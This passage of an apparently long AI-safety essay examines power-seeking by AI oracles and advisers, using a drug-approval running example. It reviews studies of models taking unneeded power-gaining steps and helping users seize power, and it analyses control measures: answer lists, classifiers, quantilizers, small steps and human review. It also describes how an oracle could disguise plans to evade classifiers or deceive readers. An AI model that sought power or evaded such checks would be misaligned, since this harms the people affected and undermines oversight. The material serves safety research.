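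Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues changed one condition at a time to examine why. Blocking the official procedure raised the rate from 4 in 210 runs to 37 in 210. Telling the models that success was critical made no difference. When the rules permitted the shortcut, the rate was 7.6 percentage points lower if the shortcut no longer helped with the task. This is good evidence that usefulness for the assigned task causes some of the behaviour, as the argument about steps that serve the question predicts. It doesn't show that the models valued credits or continued operation for their own sake.

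In the other test, *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) put seven models in charge of a Linux computer for a total of 2,800 tasks. Judging models looked for unnecessary steps that gained power. For example, a model asked to create a read-only account for an auditor might also give itself unrestricted access. The judges flagged too much, so Azarm and colleagues used human ratings to correct the counts. The corrected estimates ranged from 0 to about 5 percent per model.

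### Models that advise people

Giving users advice is closer to what an oracle does. In *PowerBench*, Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026) sent 24 models 576 requests for help in shifting power, and a judging model recorded whether each response gave any significant help. The requests didn't specify any means, so a model that helped had to suggest some.

| Request | Refused |
|---|---|
| The user gains power and nobody loses any | 3.1% |
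| Someone else loses power and the user gains none | 14.5% |
| The user takes power from someone else | 23.6% |

Models refused 13.8 percent of requests to take power when the target was one person and 41.3 percent when it was a society. They also refused more often when the user claimed to be an AI agent. On average, they helped with more than three-quarters of requests to take power from someone else. A drug company that openly asked how to gain influence over its regulator could probably find a model to help. But the head of the company in the running example asks only for approval of a drug, and Martorell and colleagues did not measure how often a model would respond by suggesting a campaign against the regulator.

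Studies of foreign policy come closer, because the model advises a state on a problem and may or may not recommend gaining power. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 400 expert-written scenarios. In some, the options included balancing, which means modestly strengthening the state or joining allies against a threat, and power maximisation, which means seeking dominance. The models tended to recommend balancing most and power maximisation least. Balancing can still include acquiring resources, so the result is more about how much power the models recommend seeking than whether they recommend seeking any.

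*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a later study by many of the same researchers, tested eight models on 151 nuclear policy scenarios. It varied which state received the advice and repeated every prompt five times. When asked whether a state should pursue nuclear weapons, each model recommended against it in 99 to 100 percent of responses. Nuclear weapons can help a state deter attack and win concessions, so a planner that considered only the state's security would probably recommend them at least sometimes. Something else must have influenced the answers, perhaps the norms in the models' training texts or later safety training.

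The same models were less restrained when they advised nuclear-armed states in a crisis. They chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 percent of responses, depending on the model, and nearly all of these were threats. The average rate of threats or use was 31 percent when the model advised North Korea and 10 percent when it advised the United States. All five runs gave the same answer for only 43 percent of the crisis prompts. These results suggest that a model that almost never recommends acquiring a nuclear weapon may still recommend threatening to use one.

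Both foreign-policy studies offered the models a fixed list of options. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of the nuclear questions, models chose it in 14 of 24 responses about arms control, and each time proposed cooperation with conditions. An oracle asked for a full plan could attach conditions like these, or add steps nobody had thought to list.

### Leading questions and missing baselines

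*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute, criticises much of the evidence in this field. It compares research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that people don't want, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Trainers reported that a chimpanzee called Nim was producing sentences. When the psychologist Herb Terrace reviewed the recordings, he found that the trainers had been prompting Nim's signs without realising it.

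Summerfield and colleagues argue that studies of scheming often rely on anecdotes, lack hypotheses and control conditions, have no clear theory of what would count as evidence, and describe models as if they had human intentions. In one study, a model blackmailed an employee in a story in which it had no other way to reach its goal. In another, language models played chess against a strong chess program, and the researchers' definition of cheating included unexpected moves, which might simply have been bad play.

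Some of this applies to the measurements above. In one InstrumentalEval task, the model is told to ensure the success of a climate conference and to give its plan, "including any steps you might take that humans may not immediately notice". A model that lists hidden steps may only be following the prompt. The office tasks avoid this problem because their prompts never mention the shortcut and the varied conditions serve as controls. But their highest rate came from runs with the official procedure blocked, so it shows what models do in that situation, not how often the situation arises.

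The criticism of human-like language matters less for an oracle's plans. Researchers only need to read the drug company's plan to see whether it includes buying a supplier, whereas they need to know what drives the oracle's answers to find out whether it seeks power for itself.

Missing baselines are a bigger problem for advice. If 40 of 100 plans from a model began with raising money, human consultants might recommend that more or less often. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that their nuclear study has no human answers for comparison. Those answers would help separate recommendations that the question calls for from those that training added.

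### Changing only the reward's horizon

None of these studies trains one model with both a short and a long reward horizon and counts the instrumental steps in the plans each version recommends, and nobody may have run that experiment yet. The closest substitute is mathematical. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models an oracle that can only give advice and earns approval in every round. Let ε_t be the share of a person's behaviour that follows the advice in round *t*. It changes according to

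ε_(t+1) = (1 − δ) · ε_t + η · (1 − ε_t),

where η is how strongly a message builds reliance and δ is how fast reliance fades. If ε_t is 0.20, η is 0.10 and reliance doesn't fade, the next value is 0.28.

Building reliance is an investment, which Oberman compares to acquiring resources. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a message designed to build reliance earns 0.5 less approval now but adds 0.1 in every later round. In a session of *n* rounds, sending it first changes the total by

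0.1 · (n − 1) − 0.5,

which is positive only if the session lasts at least seven rounds. In Oberman's own worked example, the best policy never builds reliance in sessions of 15 rounds but does so in sessions of 16.

The result supports using episodic rewards to remove steps that serve the oracle's own score. It doesn't cover steps that serve the goal in a question, because the model contains no question with a distant goal. The model also describes the best policy for a given reward, which a trained oracle may not follow. An oracle that had come to care about its score in later sessions might encourage users to rely on it in sessions of any length.

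## Measures that act on the content of the plan

Changing how an oracle earns reward does not change the question, and under most of the arrangements discussed so far, the oracle still answers the drug company's question with plan B or plan C. People can also intervene on the answer by limiting what the oracle may print, excluding some plans from its search, choosing less aggressively among the good ones, asking for less at a time, or reading the plan and rejecting it. These measures apply to a step whatever the reason for it, so they can also remove steps that serve only the goal stated in the question.

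### A fixed list of allowed answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, can return only an item from a list L that people have checked. Even an arbitrarily intelligent oracle therefore can't print *e*, the output that leads to its release. In the most extreme version, the only answers are yes and no. To allow free-form answers, people could estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and permit only shorter answers.

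People always see this oracle's answer, and they may act on it before the oracle is scored. If L is a list of companies and the question is whose shares will do best next week, a possible reward for naming company *o* is

R(*o*) = (|L| − r(*o*)) / (|L| − 1),

where |L| is the number of companies and r(*o*) is the company's rank at the end of the week. With ten companies, naming the eventual winner earns 1 and naming the third-best earns 7/9.

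The answer can now influence the oracle's reward. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions that are "top answer preserving", meaning the best answer is the same whether the oracle gives an answer or returns a blank. Suppose three companies have chances of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 of being first to market with a new drug if the oracle returns a blank. Naming the first company would raise its chance to 0.6, but naming the third would attract enough investors to raise its chance to 0.7, so the oracle names the third. This question isn't top answer preserving, and the oracle has a control incentive over the investors.

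For the head of the drug company, the result depends on which plans the list's author included. If the reward rises with the chance of approval, the oracle returns C from a list of A, B and C, and B from a list of only A and B. Leaving out every plan that buys the supplier rules out that purchase completely, which none of the reward designs does.

An oracle that can only choose from a list of plans is less useful. Choosing from 32 plans conveys five bits of information, and someone else has to write all 32. It can also be hard to tell whether the oracle chose well. For research projects, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest funding the oracle's choice and another project drawn at random, then rewarding the oracle for how much better its choice did. The assessment can be entirely subjective, but this method still requires funding two projects.

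The oracle's reward must also be episodic. Otherwise the oracle could give a series of answers that are each safe but dangerous together. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe the same problem with two oracles. People trust any message of up to five bits, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so they ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the rest. If neither oracle can earn its reward until both halves have arrived, each can supply half of a dangerous message. People have checked the 32 possible five-bit messages but not the 1,024 pairs those messages can form. Armstrong and O'Rourke propose verifying the first oracle's answer, rewarding that oracle and shutting it down before starting the second. This works only if the first half can be judged alone.

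A 32-item list allows more than 33 million sequences of advice over five monthly questions. "Raise money", "hire staff with review experience" and "propose regular technical meetings" might all be on the list, and together they come close to plan C. Episodic reward removes the oracle's reason to build such a sequence for its own benefit. But if each item is the best available answer to that month's question about approval, the company can still receive the whole sequence.

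Making the oracle choose its answer from a list is among the measures here that depend least on its motives. An oracle with a stake in the outcome can still pick the item that suits it best, but one answer can do no more damage than the worst item on the list.

### A safety constraint on the search

A constraint lets the oracle consider anything except what people rule out. The resulting loss in the chance of success is Turner's alignment tax. Ruling out interference with the regulator lowers the drug company's chance of success by 0.10, because the oracle returns plan B instead of plan C. Ruling out the purchase of the supplier as well leaves plan A, with an alignment tax of 0.35.

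How much a constraint lowers the chance of approval depends on what other plans exist. Suppose the company could raise money and sign a ten-year contract with the supplier instead of buying it, and that this plan had a 0.50 chance of approval. The stricter constraint would then lower the chance of approval by only 0.15, and competitors could still buy the ingredient. A more thorough search for acceptable plans can therefore reduce the loss, although the company would still begin by raising money.

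A penalty protects less well than an exclusion. A penalty of 0.20, like the one the head of the company applied to BoMAI's plans, puts C below B. But if a better campaign raised C's chance of success to 0.80, C would score 0.60 after the penalty and the oracle would return it again.

Turner assumes a correct constraint for the sake of argument. In practice, the constraint might be a trained classifier, which makes mistakes. Suppose the oracle considers 1,000 versions of plan C, and the classifier has a 1 percent chance of wrongly passing each one, independently of the others. On average ten will pass, and the chance that at least one does is above 99.99 percent. An oracle that returns the highest-scoring plan to pass the classifier will then almost certainly return a version of C. If the oracle considered only five versions, the chance that at least one would pass is about 5 percent, so the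 same classifier becomes less safe as the oracle searches more widely.

An oracle with a stake in the outcome would have its own reason to look for these mistakes. It might, for instance, describe a purchase of computers as laboratory equipment. A separate program therefore has to apply the constraint, as the guardrail does in Bengio and colleagues' design. That program should judge what the plan would do instead of relying on the oracle's description.

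### Sampling from the best ordinary plans

The classifier's errors matter so much because the oracle always takes the top plan. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed a system called a quantilizer, which does not always take the top plan. It needs a base distribution, such as the plans people would write, each weighted by how likely they are to write it. *When to use quantilization* defines a *q*-quantilizer as a system that sorts that distribution by expected usefulness and returns a random choice from the top fraction *q*. With *q* = 0.1, it picks at random from the best tenth of the distribution.

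MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises Taylor's main guarantee: relying on a 0.1-quantilizer has an expected cost at most 10 times that of relying on the base distribution, and for a 0.01-quantilizer the factor is at most 100. The reason is short. Write γ(*p*) for the probability of plan *p* in the base distribution and Q(*p*) for its probability after quantilizing. Restricting the draw to a fraction *q* can make a plan at most 1/*q* times as likely, so Q(*p*) ≤ γ(*p*)/*q*. If the harm c(*p*) is never negative, multiplying by it and adding up over all plans gives

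E_Q[c] ≤ E_γ[c] / *q*.

This holds even if nobody knows which plans are harmful. Taylor also shows that quantilizing is the best strategy that gives this kind of guarantee. Any rule that satisfies the limit for every possible pattern of harm must keep each plan's probability below γ(*p*)/*q*, and the most useful such rule gives the best plans as much probability as this cap allows.

The drug company can take its base distribution from the 100 consulting teams, of which 70 would propose plan A, 28 plan B and 2 plan C. Suppose, for illustration, that plan C does 100 units of harm and the other plans do none.

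| Fraction *q* | Chance of A | Chance of B | Chance of C | Chance of approval | Expected harm | Limit on expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (copy the consultants) | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.38 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.56 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.57 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.65 | 100 | 200 |

Reducing *q* from 1 to 0.3 raises approval a lot and adds little harm. Reducing it further to 0.1 adds almost no approval and triples the harm, because 2 percent of consultants recommend C. If only one consultant in a million recommended C, a 0.1-quantilizer would return it at most once in 100,000 answers, while a planner that takes the highest-scoring plan would return it every time.

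The guarantee is relative to what people ordinarily do, so it does little about plan B. Buying a supplier is common business practice, and the 0.1-quantilizer raises its probability from 28 to 80 percent. *When to use quantilization* gives the intuition that a teacher writing a reward may forget some possible failures but shouldn't leave out the mistakes they often make themselves. Similarly, if the head of the company objects to buying suppliers, she has to include that objection in the score, because she can't count on the purchase being rare.

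Quantilizing also addresses an old worry about systems that settle for a good enough plan, which is that building a maximiser is often good enough. MIRI notes that a quantilizer will avoid such delegation if it is very unlikely under the base distribution. If one consultant in a thousand would tell the company to hand its decisions to an autonomous AI, a 0.1-quantilizer would recommend this at most one time in a hundred. The share of consultants who would give this advice could grow quickly as ordinary companies start using such systems, and that would raise the limit.

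Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, and the inequality suggests why. If each of five sessions can make a step ten times as likely, a harmful sequence that needs a particular step in each session can become 100,000 times as likely. These quantilizers also behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected usefulness.

The inequality that limits a quantilizer's harm also limits its chance of success, because neither quantity can be negative. If one human plan in a million would cure a certain cancer, a 0.01-quantilizer would succeed at most once in 10,000 attempts. A 50% chance of success would require a *q* of at most two in a million, which would raise the limit on harm to at least 500,000 times the human level. Quantilizing therefore protects people best on tasks they can nearly do already, while the plan-space argument gives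 most cause for concern about harder ones.

How well quantilization protects against an oracle with a stake in the outcome depends on who writes the drafts. Suppose real consultants write 100 plans, the oracle ranks them, and a separate program picks one of the top ten at random. A dishonest oracle can put any ten plans at the top, but no plan has more than a one-in-ten chance of being chosen, and none can contain a message from the oracle. If the oracle is instead asked to write the drafts itself by imitating consultants, the base distribution is no longer trusted, and the guarantee doesn't limit harm relative to what real consultants' plans would cause.

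### Asking for smaller steps

Farquhar and colleagues advise designers using MONA to limit each step to the largest unit they can evaluate accurately. Each step should also be too small, by a safe margin, to do unacceptable damage by itself, because MONA removes only the incentive for hacks that need several steps. Such a step might be quite long for a weak system, but they warn that it might have to be very short for a strongly superhuman one, and the length required is unknown.

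The head of the drug company could ask each month what to do next instead of requesting a five-year plan. "Approach two banks" is easy to judge, and if the money arrives early, she can stop before buying the supplier. With the full text of plan C, she would have had to decide whether to approve the fundraising, the purchase and the campaign all at once.

Small steps can also add up to a large one. Suppose the regulator has 20 drug reviewers and the oracle recommends hiring one of them each month. No single hire looks like an attack on a public body, but after a year the regulator has lost 12 of them. To catch this, she has to judge the steps' combined effect as well as the latest step. Farquhar and colleagues suspect that a sequence of steps, with all its branches and conditions, tends to be harder to evaluate than one step of similar length, although a very long single step is also very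 hard.

Smaller steps give the reader more chances to refuse, but the oracle will still begin with the banks because the goal is as distant as before.

The effect of smaller steps depends on the oracle's motives. An oracle rewarded across all 60 months has 60 opportunities to prepare the reader for later advice, while one that prints a single plan and stops has only one. Smaller steps therefore need a reward that covers only the current answer, as in MONA, with approval given without waiting for results. They also make each answer easier to check, which reduces MONA's remaining problem, that a single answer can be deceptive.

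### Reading the plan before acting

People can also read the plan and decline to follow it. Raemon and Wentworth doubt that readers would recognise the bad plans. In *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, they add that readers may have to go through a great many plans before reaching a good one.

The two problems reinforce each other. Suppose a reader accepts every good plan but also wrongly accepts 5 percent of bad ones. If half the oracle's plans are good, about 95 percent of the plans the reader accepts will be good. If only one plan in 10,000 is good, that figure falls to 0.2 percent, and at half an hour per plan the reader will need about 5,000 hours to reach each good one. The share of good plans, and therefore the reader's reliability, depends on how the oracle drafts its plans.

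One way to improve the drafts is to train the oracle on what readers accept. Raemon wasn't sure whether training for "reasonable seeming plans" would make things better or worse, since it might produce deceptive ones. An oracle rewarded only for sounding effective learns to propose C openly. If the plan must also sound acceptable, the oracle can either drop the campaign against the regulator or disguise it, as BoMAI could. Which it learns depends on how often readers detect the disguise.

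### How well people and models judge proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how consistently experts judge one kind of plan, the research proposal. The AI model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals for AI safety experiments, and ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. At first, two researchers comparing the same pair of proposals preferred the same one 53 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected by chance. After pairs of researchers had discussed their disagreements, the judgements they reported being strongly confident in matched those of outside colleagues 68 percent of the time.

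Baig and colleagues built a test of 92 pairs from the clearest cases and estimated expert accuracy on it at 77 percent. The best model they tried, Claude Fable 5, scored 60 percent, and nearly all the others were close to chance. Reversing the order of two proposals shifted a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its prompt, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 did better on pairs written for different prompts, scoring 69 percent.

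Baig and colleagues traced 17 percent of the human disagreement to one researcher misreading the text, which is easy to fix because a second reader can catch the error. Another 23 percent came from different expectations, for example about whether a technique would generalise, and 21 percent from giving different weights to qualities such as importance and novelty. A company board discussing plan B would probably disagree for similar reasons.

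The test measures whether experts agree on which proposal is better. Experts can agree and still be wrong, and judging which proposal is better is a different task from judging whether one is dangerous. A reader who can't say whether B is better than A may still notice that C weakens a regulator. A commenter on *TASTE* also calculated that the researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and thought that was too little to form a considered opinion.

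In another study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), 43 researchers each carried out a randomly assigned idea written by either an expert or a language model, and reviewers scored the ideas before and after execution. Scores for the models' ideas fell significantly more on every measure. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), their average score for expected effectiveness fell from 6.00 to 4.13, while the score for the human ideas went from 4.83 to 4.78. Reviewers who had only the written ideas would have funded the models' ideas, which ended up scoring lower, though the final difference in effectiveness was too small to be conclusive.

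*IdeaTaste* (2026) suggests a possible cause. In blind reviews, experts rated AI-written proposals below published human papers, but the gap was smallest for presentation and largest for expected success. A reader who takes polish as a sign of quality will therefore overrate the AI-written proposals. As far as anyone knows, none of these models was trying to get a harmful plan past its readers, so the results cover only an easier version of the problem.

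Models are improving faster at planning that gets feedback. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models designed a series of machine-learning experiments while a separate program ran them and reported the results. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the best human expert's score with less than half the computing. *TASTE* used different tasks and models, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but together they suggest that people may soon receive plans from systems that are better at making them than anyone is at judging them on paper.

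Inspection is least reliable when the oracle gains something from the reader's decision. A reader who misses 5 percent of honest mistakes might miss half of the bad plans that an oracle wrote to get past her. If the oracle gains nothing from her decision, as when it predicts what consultants would write, its bad plans contain ordinary human mistakes, which she has some practice at finding.

### Using the measures together

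The drug company could combine several of these measures. Suppose 2 of the hundred consultants' plans are like C. A classifier removes 90 percent of plans that weaken the regulator, so on average 0.2 plans like C remain. A counterfactual oracle, which has no incentive to distort the ranking, ranks the remaining plans by their estimated chance of approval, and a program draws one of the top ten at random. If any remaining plan like C reaches the top ten, the chance of drawing one is 0.2/10, or 2 percent. If the head of the company recognises such a plan half the time and asks for another draw, she follows one in about 1 percent of cases.

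In nearly all the others she receives plan B. It ranks above every version of A, the classifier had no instruction to exclude it, and she finds nothing wrong when she reads it. Her company raises the money and buys the only supplier of the ingredient. To prevent that, she or someone with authority over her would have to decide beforehand that such a purchase is unacceptable, and accept a lower chance of getting the drug approved.
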